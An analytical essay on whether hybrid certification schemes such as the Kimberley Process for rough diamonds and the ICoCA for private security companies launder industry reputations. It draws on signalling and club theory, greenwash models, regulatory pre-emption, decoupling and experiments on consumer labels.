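# Do hybrid certification schemes launder industry reputations?

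## What the schemes certify and what the charge says

A hybrid certification scheme is an international arrangement in which states, companies and usually civil society groups set a standard and certify or list those who meet it. The two best-known schemes cover industries with bad reputations. The Kimberley Process covers rough diamonds, which rebel armies in Africa sold during the 1990s to fund their wars. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) covers private security companies, which became notorious when guards from the American firm Blackwater killed Iraqi civilians in 2007. Critics accuse such schemes of reputation laundering, which means improving the reputation of firms or an industry more than their change in conduct warrants. Defenders reply that the schemes set a minimum standard where there had been almost none. Critics have since made a similar charge against artificial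 intelligence companies, whose safety pledges they call "safety-washing."

Any judgement on the charge has to start from what each scheme certifies, which is narrower than someone buying a ring would probably guess.

### Rough diamonds: a certificate for each shipment

Many African diamonds lie in river gravels, where a digger can reach them with a shovel and a sieve. According to the Indian Express (2026), rebels' diamonds could enter the legitimate trade because these alluvial stones were easy to extract, monitoring was weak and diamonds were smuggled across borders. The UN Security Council restricted diamond imports from Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia, but the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) states that these sanctions failed to stop the flow. In May 2000 the diamond-producing states of southern Africa met in Kimberley, South Africa, to look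 for a remedy, and the UN General Assembly took up the matter that December. Governments, diamond companies and civil society groups then negotiated a certification scheme. It began on 1 January 2003, according to *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017), a critical paper from the Canadian non-governmental organisation IMPACT.

Under the scheme, each shipment of rough stones may leave a participating country only in a tamper-resistant container with a certificate that the exporting government has validated. The certificate carries a unique number, the carat weight, the value in dollars and the names of the exporter and importer. When the shipment arrives, the importing government checks the certificate and confirms receipt to the exporting government. Under the Council of the European Union's rules, officials may open every container or use a risk analysis to choose which to open. They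 then have ten working days to confirm the certificate. If a seal is broken or the papers do not match, they detain the shipment.

Much of the Kimberley Process's force comes from its rule that participants may not trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme, which leaves a country that stays out with almost nobody to sell to. The Kimberley Process, in *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, lists 60 participants representing 86 countries, counting the European Union as one participant. News India Times, in *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* (2026), puts their share of world production at 99.8 percent.

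Nobody in this chain tests where a stone came from. The Kimberley Process acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a method for doing so, and the scheme relies on administrative controls from mine to export. A certificate is therefore only as reliable as the controls of the government that issued it. When a trading centre mixes stones from several countries and re-exports them, the new certificate need not name those countries, because the minimum requirements call for a country of origin only on unmixed parcels. A European exporter who belongs to an approved trade organisation may prove lawful import with their own signed declaration. Once diamonds are polished, they no longer need a certificate, and the trade relies on a separate "System of Warranties", under which sellers write on each invoice that the diamonds are conflict free, based on personal knowledge or a written guarantee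 from their own supplier.

Governments also undertake to keep out only a small class of stones. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance war against legitimate governments, as UN resolutions describe them. This definition does not cover diamonds that government soldiers took from villagers by force, that children dug up, or whose sale helps a recognised state pay for an invasion. Delegates to the 2025 annual meeting considered a much longer definition but did not adopt it. Jewellery Monthly's *Kimberley Process Urged to Adopt Expanded Definition of Conflict Diamonds* (2025) says it included forced and child labour, systemic violence by state or private actors, corruption and extortion. Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026) lists the next meeting's four decisions,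 which concerned funding, budget and leadership.

Changing the definition requires the consent of every participant, and only governments are participants. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, a trade-press report from December 2026, traces the 2025 deadlock to a split over state violence. Western governments wanted the definition to cover armed state actors, while many African producers argued that this would politicise the scheme and undermine sovereignty. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, and a coalition of civil society groups attend as observers, who can monitor, advise and object but not vote. Governments also control scrutiny of themselves, since a review mission from other participants can visit a country only with that country's consent, and the mission's report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website.

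### Private security: vouching for the firm

The security scheme grew out of a different kind of gap, between national legal systems. In 2007, Blackwater guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in the shooting at Nisour Square in Baghdad. An American court convicted four of the guards seven years later, according to *The Private Security Industry and Human Rights* (2014) by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation. Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser (2016) explain in *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct* why such cases fall into this gap. A security company may have its headquarters in one state, work in a second and take its contract from a third. The home state's law often does not reach abroad, and the state where people get hurt may have barely functioning courts.

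Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) opened talks between governments in 2006, and 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document in September 2008. The document is addressed to states. One part sets out what existing international law requires of the state that hires a security company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. The other collects good practices for licensing and supervising these companies. ICRC's *The Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies* (2009) describes it as not legally binding. According to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) page *The Montreux Document*, 61 states and three international organisations now support it.

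Two years later, in November 2010, 58 companies signed a text of their own, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. The code turns human rights and humanitarian law into rules that a firm can apply. It limits the use of force and detention, bans torture and trafficking, and sets requirements for vetting, training, weapons management and grievance handling. It applies in "complex environments", meaning places where war, disaster or decay has left the state unable to keep order. Within three years, more than 700 companies had signed.

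Signing the Code was only a public promise, so its drafters had provided for an independent body to oversee it. Governments, companies and civil society groups founded that body, ICoCA, in Geneva in 2013. According to Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser, ICoCA certifies member companies by assessing whether their internal systems and policies meet the Code, monitors their compliance, and handles complaints. IHRB counted a little over 140 member companies in October 2014, about a fifth of the number that had signed the Code. Membership dues and business failures may explain some of the difference, but it could also be that many firms wanted to be associated with the Code without anyone checking on them.

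ICoCA spreads power more evenly than the Kimberley Process does. Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold four of the twelve board seats. ICoCA's *Articles of Association* give every member one vote and require two-thirds of the members present in each group to approve an amendment to the Code. Civil society members can therefore block a change that weakens the Code, whereas in the Kimberley Process they can only protest.

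The schemes differ most in who gets the credit. In the Kimberley Process, governments certify shipments, and no company earns a certificate for its own conduct. The Kimberley Process states that it does not certify individual jewellers. The credit goes to the whole diamond trade, including shops that have never dealt with the scheme. ICoCA vouches for named firms, so the credit goes to a particular company and ICoCA can withdraw it. Member firms value this credit. In testimonials published by ICoCA, the head of a Lebanese company credits membership with a competitive advantage, and the head of a firm in Somalia writes that it gives clients confidence. These testimonials are advertisements and don't show how large the benefit is. Public contracts are better evidence. IHRB reported that by 2014 Switzerland, the United States, the United Kingdom and the United Nations all required their security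 contractors either to join ICoCA or to show in some other way that they complied with the Code.

### The charge

Accusing a scheme of reputation laundering means comparing a firm's reputational gain with its change in conduct. The reputational gain is the trust, sales, contracts or relief from regulation that the firm gets from belonging to the scheme. The change in conduct is the difference between what the firm does under the scheme and what it would have done without it. Both depend on what would have happened without the scheme, which nobody can observe.

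A little notation makes the demand on the evidence plain. Let *T* stand for the trust that outsiders place in a firm and *C* for its conduct, with 1 for the world that has the scheme and 0 for the world that lacks it. The reputational gain is *T*₁ − *T*₀ and the change in conduct is *C*₁ − *C*₀. Since trust and conduct have no common unit, the comparison needs one more term: *W*, the extra trust that a well-informed outsider would grant for a change of that size. Laundering occurs when

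*T*₁ − *T*₀ > *W*.

A critic who documents abuses by certified firms has measured only *C*₁, and the firms might have behaved even worse without the scheme. A defender who points to improved conduct has the same problem, because the conduct might have improved anyway.

"Without the scheme" can also mean either that one firm stays out while the others join or that the scheme never existed. The first comparison makes sense for ICoCA, because many security companies are not members. It hardly makes sense for the Kimberley Process, which covers nearly all diamond production, so that membership gives no seller an edge over the rest. The gain that matters there is the whole industry's, compared with a world in which shoppers still associate diamonds with war.

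A gain in reputation does not seem scandalous in itself, though critics sometimes treat it that way. The Kimberley scheme's founders never hid that they wanted to protect the diamond trade. Its preamble refers to preventing conflict diamonds from harming the market in legitimate ones, on which many developing countries depend. *Kimberly Process* (Milovanovic 2012), written by the scheme's then chair, describes maintaining the gems' reputation as one of the founders' aims. A firm can also gain trust legitimately without changing anything. If outsiders could not previously tell a careful company from a careless one, the careful company may deserve more trust than it had, and a certificate that identifies it helps them. The company's gain in reputation exceeds its change in conduct, but nobody has been fooled. The laundering charge properly applies when a certificate leaves outsiders with a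 better opinion of an industry than the facts support. This can happen in four ways, which critics often conflate.

The certificate may be false. In the diamond trade, this means that stones that meet the scheme's own definition of conflict diamonds travel with valid papers. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, published by the Belgian research group IPIS and the scheme's own civil society observers, alleges that this happened with diamonds from two countries under embargo, Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic. It argues that because governments caught only a handful of shipments, hundreds of thousands of carats of conflict diamonds must have entered the market. That inference depends on independent estimates of how much the two countries continued to produce. An ICoCA certificate would be false if the company lacked the policies and systems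 that the assessors credited it with.

An accurate certificate can mislead people who read too much into it. A Kimberley certificate is required to state only that the stones "have been handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme. On its website, the Kimberley Process presents the same document as certifying that diamonds are "conflict-free", and the Indian Express tells its readers that the certificate guarantees this. IPIS reports that sellers go further and use the certificate as an "ethical seal of approval". It calls the result greenwashing, in the broad sense of presenting environmental or social conduct as better than it is. Its examples are diamonds that help Russia finance the war in Ukraine and diamonds that the Wagner mercenary group traded in the Central African Republic. Certificates for such stones can be entirely accurate, because neither Russia nor Wagner is a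 rebel movement fighting a legitimate government. ICoCA certification carries a similar risk, because it covers systems and policies but a client may take it as a finding about how guards behave at a checkpoint. A firm can pass an assessment of its policies even when its practice doesn't match them, a gap that organisation scholars call decoupling.

Another version of the charge is that the scheme lets weak members benefit from the reputation of strong ones. Every Kimberley certificate has the same title and the same attestation, whether it comes from a country with a few fenced industrial mines or from one where diggers work thousands of scattered pits. IPIS considers it unrealistic to expect governments in the second kind of country to vouch for all domestic trade. Professional buyers can partly correct for this, at least while a parcel is unmixed and its certificate names the country of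 origin. Shoppers can't, because they see neither the parcel nor the certificate. In a scheme whose members are firms, the danger is adverse selection, in which poor performers tend to join because they gain most from the scheme's reputation. If enough of them join, that reputation loses its value for the careful firms that built it.

The last version of the charge is that voluntary action may reduce the demand for binding regulation, an effect known as pre-emption, so that the industry enjoys both a better reputation and lighter rules. There is some evidence that officials use the schemes to argue against new regulation. News India Times reported that in November 2026 India's ambassador to the United Nations, whose country chaired the Kimberley Process that year, presented the scheme as a model and urged governments to rely on existing frameworks rather than draft global mandates he considered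 redundant. Private security is also the subject of UN negotiations on an international instrument. *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026), from DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed and security forces, describes these talks, which began in 2017 and were still going on in 2026. But their length is weak evidence that the Code slowed them. The objections that DCAF records from the April 2026 session were conflicts with existing national and international law and the burden on companies that operate lawfully, and states raise such objections to most treaties.

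The schemes can also lead to binding law rather than replace it. Participants in the Kimberley Process enact it in national law, although it is not a treaty, and a European trader who ignores it faces legal penalties. Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser recommend that states write ICoCA membership into their licensing and hiring rules, which would make the voluntary scheme part of regulation. Whether a scheme replaces law or leads to it is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between countries.

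The distinction between these charges matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. If the Kimberley participants had adopted the longer definition in 2025 without changing their controls, shoppers who take "conflict-free" to mean free of child labour and state violence would have been reading the certificate correctly. But far more certificates would have been false, because the same officials would have been using the same paperwork to vouch for working conditions and the conduct of soldiers. The narrow definition keeps most certificates true but makes them easy to misread.

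### The defenders' claim

Defenders of these schemes argue that they raise the baseline, the minimum standard of conduct that firms in an industry actually meet. They rarely argue that certified industries are clean. They claim that the baseline is higher than it would have been without the scheme, and that the realistic alternative at the time was no rule at all rather than a stricter one. Milovanovic wrote that the diamond scheme had set a benchmark and a level playing field for the trade. IANS's *World's largest importer of uncut diamonds, India at UN projects way to* (2026) covers a speech in which India's ambassador said that the scheme had curbed conflict diamonds and kept legitimate trade open. For private security, IHRB accepted that debate about national laws and treaties would continue and judged ICoCA the best way to improve standards in the meantime.

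The second part of the claim has some plausibility. Sanctions had already failed to keep rebel diamonds off the market, and security companies were working in countries whose courts could not reach them. The first part needs more evidence than its supporters usually offer. The Kimberley Process estimates, together with the United Nations, that conflict diamonds now make up less than 0.1 percent of world production, and it reports that Sierra Leone's legal diamond exports have grown a hundredfold since its war ended in 2002. The share depends on the definition, and a definition confined to rebels will give a very low figure whenever few rebels hold diamond fields. Sierra Leone's war ended before the scheme began. Peace alone would have brought miners and exporters back, and some of the growth may consist of stones that were previously smuggled out. A shift from smuggling to legal export would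 count in the scheme's favour if certification caused it, since legal exports are taxed, but the export total cannot separate the effect of certification from that of peace.

The two sides contradict each other less than the tone of the dispute suggests. If a scheme raised the baseline a little and earned the industry a great deal of trust, the defenders would be right that conduct had improved, and the critics would be right that the industry got more credit than it had earned. False certificates, broad readings of what a certificate covers, and borrowed names are all compatible with some improvement. Only the argument that schemes delay legislation directly contradicts the defence, because the two sides disagree about what governments would have done without the scheme.

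### What each kind of evidence could show

Theory can identify the conditions under which a certificate earns more trust than it should, such as when outsiders cannot tell a strict standard from a lax one, but it cannot establish that those conditions hold in the diamond or security trade. Experiments can estimate the reputational gain directly. If researchers show a label to some randomly chosen shoppers and not to others, the difference in trust is an estimate of *T*₁ − *T*₀ for those shoppers, and researchers can ask what they think the label means to find out whether they read it too widely. Experiments can also test whether an auditor's pay affects what he reports, which bears on false certificates. However, they measure the response to one label over a short time, while a reputation such as that of diamonds takes years and a lot of advertising to form.

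Statistical comparisons of members with non-members are the natural way to estimate how a scheme changes conduct, but firms choose whether to join. Members that behave better may already have been better firms, and members that behave worse may have joined to improve their reputations. Researchers need records of conduct from before and after entry to separate these differences from the effect of membership. Such a comparison is possible in principle for ICoCA. The Kimberley Process has almost no non-members to compare, so a study would have to rely on the staggered dates at which countries joined, or on comparisons with other minerals that armed groups sell.

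Case records are best at establishing particular facts. One well-documented shipment can prove that a certificate was false, but not how often this happens. Minutes, drafts and speeches can show that an official cited a scheme as a reason for opposing a new law, which is probably the closest anyone will come to observing pre-emption. The defenders' counterfactual also depends on such records, mainly to establish whether any government in 2002 or 2010 had a stricter rule ready and enough support to pass it.

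## Theory: when a certificate earns more credit than it deserves

Outsiders can learn something from a certificate only if careless firms find it harder to get than careful firms do. Economists call this signalling. Let *G* be the value of scheme membership to a firm, in contracts and goodwill. Passing the audit costs a careful firm *K* and a careless firm a larger amount *L*, since the careless firm must first retrain its guards or put its records in order. When *G* is between *K* and *L*, only careful firms apply, so the certificate perfectly separates them from careless ones. When *G* is larger than both, every firm applies and passes. That is a good result if the careless firms spent *L* on real improvements and a poor one if they spent it on paperwork, but outsiders can't tell which from the certificate.

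Auditors also make mistakes, so most certificates fall somewhere between perfect and useless.

### A worked example

Take an industry of 100 firms, of which 40 are careful. All of them apply to a scheme whose auditors pass 95 percent of careful applicants and 60 percent of careless ones. The scheme then certifies 38 careful firms and 36 careless ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that a certified firm is careful:

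(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.60) = 38/74 ≈ 51%.

Before the scheme, a buyer who picked a firm at random had a 40 percent chance of finding a careful one, so the certificate is worth about 11 percentage points. Buyers who read it as a 90 percent assurance give each certified firm another 39 points that it has not earned. Stricter audits close this gap:

| Careless applicants who pass | Firms certified | Careful firms among them | Unearned credit if buyers assume 90% |
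|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 40% | 50 points |
| 60% | 74 | 51% | 39 points |
| 30% | 56 | 68% | 22 points |
| 10% | 44 | 86% | 4 points |
| 7% | 42 | 90% | none |

To deserve the buyers' confidence, the scheme would have to turn away about 93 of every 100 careless applicants.

The share of careful firms at the outset matters as much as the audit. Suppose only 100 firms in an industry of 1,000 are careful, and the auditors pass just 10 percent of the careless ones. They will certify 95 careful firms and 90 careless ones, so the probability that a certified firm is careful is again 51 percent. A certificate from a strict audit in a bad industry can be no better evidence of care than one from a lax audit in a mediocre industry. Schemes often start in industries with a poor reputation, though that reputation may be undeserved. Nash, who studied American trade associations, observes that environmental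 codes have emerged where citizens and governments think an industry unsafe or untrustworthy.

A buyer who knows the pass rates in the first example will also think less of the 26 firms that failed. Only two of them are careful, so the probability that any one of them is careful drops from 40 percent to about 8. Averaged over all 100 firms, the figure is still 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, buyers who know the true rates may revise their opinion of each firm, but their average opinion does not change. Even these buyers will trust each of the 36 careless firms with certificates 11 points more than before, and each of the two careful firms without them 32 points less. Their trust in the industry as a whole can rise only if conduct improves or if they were too pessimistic to begin with.

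The Kimberley Process covers nearly all diamond sellers, so there are few uncertified sellers to lose trust when certified sellers gain it. If the scheme makes shoppers think better of diamonds, then either the trade has improved, shoppers used to think too badly of it, or they are mistaken now.

A certificate launders a reputation only if people misjudge what it shows. A shopper may read too much into it, as with "conflict-free" diamonds. She may notice the label but not spend the afternoon it could take to find out how many applicants fail. Or the scheme may not publish its pass rates, which leaves her to guess. Hiding the rates helps careless firms only if people overestimate how strict the scheme is. Cynics may underestimate it and deny careful firms the credit they have earned.

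### Clubs and the firms that join them

The example takes the auditors' strictness as given. Club theory tries to explain why some schemes are strict and others are not. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats a voluntary environmental programme as a club whose members share a good name. Only members may use the name, and one member's use leaves no less of it for the others. Their main expense is meeting the club's standard. The name helps outsiders who want to reward responsible firms, but cannot otherwise tell which ones they are, to recognise them.

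Some firms will join a club to benefit from its name and ignore its standard, so a club needs what Potoski and Prakash call "swords": outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions. Swords and demanding standards both cost money and put off applicants. A strict club may therefore change its members a good deal but have few of them, while a lax one may grow large without changing any. A larger membership makes the club's name better known, but a club that every firm has joined can no longer single out the best ones. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash examine the same tension in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. They found that the programmes with the most generous regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, which they attribute partly to how the agency designed them.

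Potoski and Prakash also warn that, because reputations change slowly, a sponsor can earn a good name with a strict standard and then quietly weaken the standard. In the worked example, the pass rate for careless firms might start at 7 percent, and buyers would correctly learn that a certified firm has a 90 percent chance of being careful. If the pass rate then drifted up to 60 percent and buyers still assumed 90 percent, certified firms would enjoy 39 points of unearned credit without anyone having made a false statement.

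Club theory assumes that outsiders notice a club's name and are willing to pay for what it stands for, but it doesn't imply that clubs work. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, an earlier paper on the international environmental management standard ISO 14001, Potoski and Prakash judge every club by the change in its members' conduct, *C*₁ − *C*₀.

Sometimes a whole industry shares one reputation, whereas a club's reputation belongs only to its members. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls a reputation shared by an industry a "reputation commons". After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, investors marked down the shares of other chemical companies too. When outsiders cannot tell firms apart, a company gains little from being careful alone, and it benefits from its competitors'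 efforts without contributing anything. The diamond trade shares one reputation in this way, while ICoCA, which vouches for named firms, is closer to a club.

Poor performers have a particular reason to join such programmes. A member taken to court can cite its membership as evidence of due diligence, and this protection is most valuable to the firms most likely to need it. If the programme does not screen applicants, the result is adverse selection. Lenox and a colleague reported that dirtier firms did tend to join Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, which let members monitor themselves. Membership also creates moral hazard, because a protected firm has less reason to spend money on avoiding accidents.

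Adverse selection can sharply reduce the value of a certificate. If half of the 40 careful firms in the example of 100 already have loyal clients and do not apply, the auditors pass 19 careful firms and 36 careless ones, so only 35 percent of certified firms are careful. Of the 45 firms without a certificate, 21 are careful, or 47 percent, so an informed buyer would do better to choose an uncertified firm. If the auditors passed only 10 percent of careless applicants, 19 of the 25 firms certified from the same applicants would be careful, or 76 percent. Strict auditing can therefore offset most of the effect of adverse selection.

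Industry programmes have trouble being that strict. Lenox points out that competition law prevents firms from jointly boycotting an offender, and that a member facing punishment can simply resign. Based on evidence from the chemical industry, he doubts that shaming and shared norms can replace formal penalties, as some sociologists think. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, by a researcher who worked with Lenox, associates the more effective programmes with outside pressure and impartial checks. A hybrid scheme can in principle be stricter than a trade association, because firms that resign lose business wherever governments require membership.

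### Telling part of the truth

A firm can also earn too much credit without breaking any rule, by advertising a certificate for the part of its business that passed and not mentioning the rest. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) built what they believed to be the first economic model of this practice. They define greenwash as disclosing good news about environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad, which excludes outright lies. In one of their examples, taken from a campaigners' report, a cruise line pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships.

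In the model, a firm has two activities. Each succeeds with probability *r*, which adds *u* to the firm's value, or fails, which adds a smaller amount *d*. Before reporting, the manager learns each outcome with probability *θ*. He can hide an outcome but cannot invent one. An activist investigates any firm that reports a success and nothing else. If the manager has hidden a failure, the activist catches the firm with probability *α* and imposes a penalty *P*. Investors know all these probabilities and apply Bayes' rule. The key decision is whether a manager who knows of one success and one failure reports both, neither, or only the success.

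For example, let *u* be 1, *d* be 0, and *r* and *θ* both be one half. If a manager who knows of one success and one failure reports both, investors value the firm at 1. If he reports only the success, they can't distinguish him from an honest manager who knows of one success and hasn't yet learned how the other activity turned out. Such honest managers are twice as common, and their firms are worth 1.5 on average, so investors value all these firms at ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 1 = 1.33. He therefore gains by hiding the failure as long as the expected penalty, *αP*, is below 0.33. Investors overvalue each greenwashing firm by 0.33 and undervalue each honest one by 0.17. Since there are two honest firms for every greenwasher, the greenwashers' total gain equals the honest firms' total loss, as the averaging result above implies.

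In the model, more scrutiny makes some firms stop disclosing. When the expected penalty is low but not zero, a firm that investors think badly of reports everything, because a success would improve their opinion and they expect a failure anyway. A firm with an excellent reputation reports nothing, because investors already expect a success and a failure would hurt it. Firms in the middle greenwash. Once the expected penalty, *αP*, reaches *u* − *d*, the most a firm could gain by hiding a failure, no firm greenwashes. Firms with mixed records then disclose everything if *r* is below 1/(2 − *θ*) and nothing if it is above. A campaign against greenwash can thus leave the public knowing less about some of the better firms.

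The remedy in the model is for firms to know more about themselves. As *θ* approaches 1, investors conclude that a silent manager must be hiding something, and firms with mixed records disclose everything. Lyon and Maxwell use this to argue for environmental management systems, which at least tell a manager what the firm is doing. The same reasoning gives some support to ICoCA's practice of assessing a company's internal systems, because a security company that has to log every use of force cannot plausibly claim not to know how often its guards fire.

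The model takes the firm's conduct as fixed and assumes that the activist follows a simple rule, so it cannot show whether scrutiny makes firms behave better. In *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024), firms choose both how far to cut emissions and what to say about them. Under a condition specified in the paper, firms try to raise their environmental scores above their true environmental value, and they try harder the more investors care about the environment.

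### Heading off a law

The theories so far concern trust in particular firms. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) instead examine how voluntary action affects the demand for law. In the version they circulated in 1998, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers observe this and decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules, which takes time and money. If they do, firms lobby against them, and the outcome determines how much more the firms must cut.

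Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and organising to get it would cost them 4. Leaving aside their other lobbying expenses and the effect of voluntary cuts on the eventual law, they will not organise once firms voluntarily do something worth 6 to them. Pre-emption works only for a middling range of organising costs. If organising costs almost nothing, firms would have to concede nearly everything the law would give, and may prefer to fight. If it is very expensive, consumers won't organise anyway, so firms have no reason to concede anything. People shot at a checkpoint in a country with barely functioning courts would find it very hard to organise in the capitals where security companies are based. On this theory, the companies had little to fear from them directly, and any threat of regulation that led to the Code must have come from governments and campaigners acting on their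 behalf.

Maxwell and colleagues find that pre-emption benefits the public, contrary to what critics usually assume, provided that pressure from one side has only a small effect on how much the other side gains by pushing harder. Voluntary pollution cuts then raise the total cuts that a lobbying fight would eventually produce, so consumers who still choose not to fight must be better off staying out. Firms gain too, or they would not have made the cuts. But Maxwell and colleagues also find that a lobbying fight yields weaker rules than would be best for society, and that self-regulation may leave pollution control even further from that ideal. The public benefit is measured against a costly political fight, not against the well-designed law that some critics have in mind.

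It also depends on consumers seeing what the firms have done and on the firms being unable to reverse it. Both assumptions matter a great deal for the laundering charge. If the consumers in the example mistake measures worth 2 for measures worth 6, they will not organise, and will end up 4 worse off than if they had. Pre-emption harms the public most easily when another kind of laundering has already taken place, because people who overrate a scheme will also see less need for a law.

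Firms also take a risk when they self-regulate. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, show that if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more of the firms that have revealed how green they can be. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments with voters, activists and officials to test whether voluntary programmes reduce the demand for law.

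### Policies without results

In economic models, laundering is usually a calculated choice, but sociologists have long had a less sinister explanation. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the outside world expects them, and then keep their daily work separate from them. On this account, a security company may write a human rights policy because outsiders expect one, just as they expect an annual report, and its guards may never see the policy.

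*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does everything the policy requires but doesn't achieve the intended result. A customs officer may check every seal and serial number on a parcel of mixed diamonds without learning which mines the stones came from. This second gap is harder for outsiders to detect, because an auditor who compares the firm's practice with the rules will find nothing wrong. Stricter audits might even widen it. Uniform rules make compliance easier to check, but they may suit few of the mines or farms that have to follow them. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) replies to an article by Wijen on this trade-off in sustainability standards. The pass rates in the worked example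 rest on the assumption that "careful" means what the buyer cares about, and better auditing won't help if it doesn't.

Decoupling need not be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without central coordination, the gap sometimes emerged without anyone intending it. Laundering depends on the credit a firm gets, not on its motives, so proving it does not require evidence of bad faith. Motive still matters for the remedy, because a threat of expulsion may work on a company that is cheating, but one that has lost track of its subcontractors needs better management.

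### Why unkept promises may still do good

The opposing theory accepts that firms often promise more than they do. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that this gap is not necessarily bad. They belong to a school of thought that regards speech as a form of action. Announcing a standard it doesn't yet meet changes a company's situation, because employees, customers and critics can now measure it against its own words. If companies could speak only of what they had already achieved, they would lose a way to push themselves to improve, and critics would lose the promises they can most easily cite against them.

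Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink described a similar process among governments in their 1999 book *The Power of Human Rights*. A government accused of abuses first denies them, then makes concessions it regards as tactical, such as releasing a few prisoners or signing a treaty. The concessions give domestic opponents and foreign critics something to cite. The dispute shifts from whether the rule applies to whether the government has kept it, and the government's conduct may eventually improve. By the same reasoning, a private security company that signed the Code purely for show would still have given campaigners a list of its obligations.

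Both versions assume that critics exist, that they can find out what is happening and that the speaker cares what they think. The campaigners on ICoCA's board meet these conditions better than a villager near an alluvial diamond field does. Some testimony suggests that the mechanism operates. Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this* summarises Lisa Koep's interviews with corporate responsibility staff in Britain, Ireland and the United States, one of whom described public statements as a "commitment device". This is weak evidence, because such staff have an interest in believing that announcements matter.

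Other work suggests that the benefit may not last. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, accepts that lofty language can attract scrutiny inside a company, but argues that managers who keep trying to persuade themselves create tensions that lead staff to disengage. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of a cosmetics company with sustainability awards, found that high ambitions raised employees' moral expectations, which let them judge later failures as hypocrisy. This finding could count for or against aspirational talk, because disappointed employees may give up, but they are also the people best placed to complain.

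Aspirational talk conflicts with the laundering theories mainly over what an audience believes. Laundering works on people who think the firm has kept its promise, while aspirational talk depends on people who know it hasn't. Both can happen at once, when shoppers trust the certificate and campaigners use the same text to embarrass the firms behind it.

### Predictions that separate the theories

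All of these theories predict that firms will sometimes claim to do more than they do, so evidence of exaggeration does not favour any one theory. The theories differ on who joins and how members change afterwards. Signalling predicts that members were better than average before joining, while adverse selection predicts that they were worse. Club theory is compatible with either but predicts that members improve after joining, most of all where the club audits them and expels offenders. Moral hazard predicts that members improve more slowly than similar non-members, or get worse.

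To apply decoupling theory, researchers need to measure policy, practice and results. If a firm's policies improve while its practice stays the same, the firm has decoupled the two. If practice improves but results do not, the standard probably requires the wrong things, and more auditing will not help.

Telling buyers the true pass rate would directly test whether their trust is misplaced. Buyers who had estimated it correctly will not change their minds, while those who took a 51 percent certificate to mean 90 percent should trust certified firms much less. More surprisingly, in Lyon and Maxwell's model, tougher campaigns against greenwash make some firms with good reputations publish less.

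Theories of pre-emption and aspirational talk make conflicting predictions about demand for legislation. If firms volunteer to pre-empt a law, they will volunteer more when legislation threatens, and demand for a law will then fall. If aspirational talk strengthens critics, demand should hold steady or grow after firms sign up, campaigners and legislators should quote the code in support of binding rules, and the gap between promise and practice should narrow over the following years. Decoupling theory gives no reason to expect that gap to narrow, even after a decade.

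## Experiments on labels, voluntary programmes and auditors

Researchers have run experiments on how people respond to labels and voluntary programmes, and on what makes auditors report honestly. They covered coffee, plastic packaging, insecticides, cars, investment funds and factory smoke. None tested the Kimberley Process or ICoCA, so each result applies to diamonds or security guards only to the extent that the situations are similar.

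### What a label earns in a shop

Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira measured how a reputational gain affects sales in 26 stores of an American grocery chain. In *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (2015), they compared sales of the two most popular bulk coffees under a fair trade label with sales under a generic placebo label, to control for the attention any new label might attract. The fair trade label raised sales by almost 10 percent.

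The researchers also raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Demand for the more expensive one held steady after an 8 percent increase. A 9 percent increase on the cheaper one cut its sales by 30 percent, so revenue from it must have fallen by about 24 percent. Many shoppers evidently liked the idea of paying farmers fairly but were unwilling to pay more for it themselves.

A 10 percent increase in sales is a reputational gain, and it gives careless firms a reason to want a label. But the experiment did not compare what shoppers believed farmers received with what farmers actually received. If the two matched, the extra sales were deserved.

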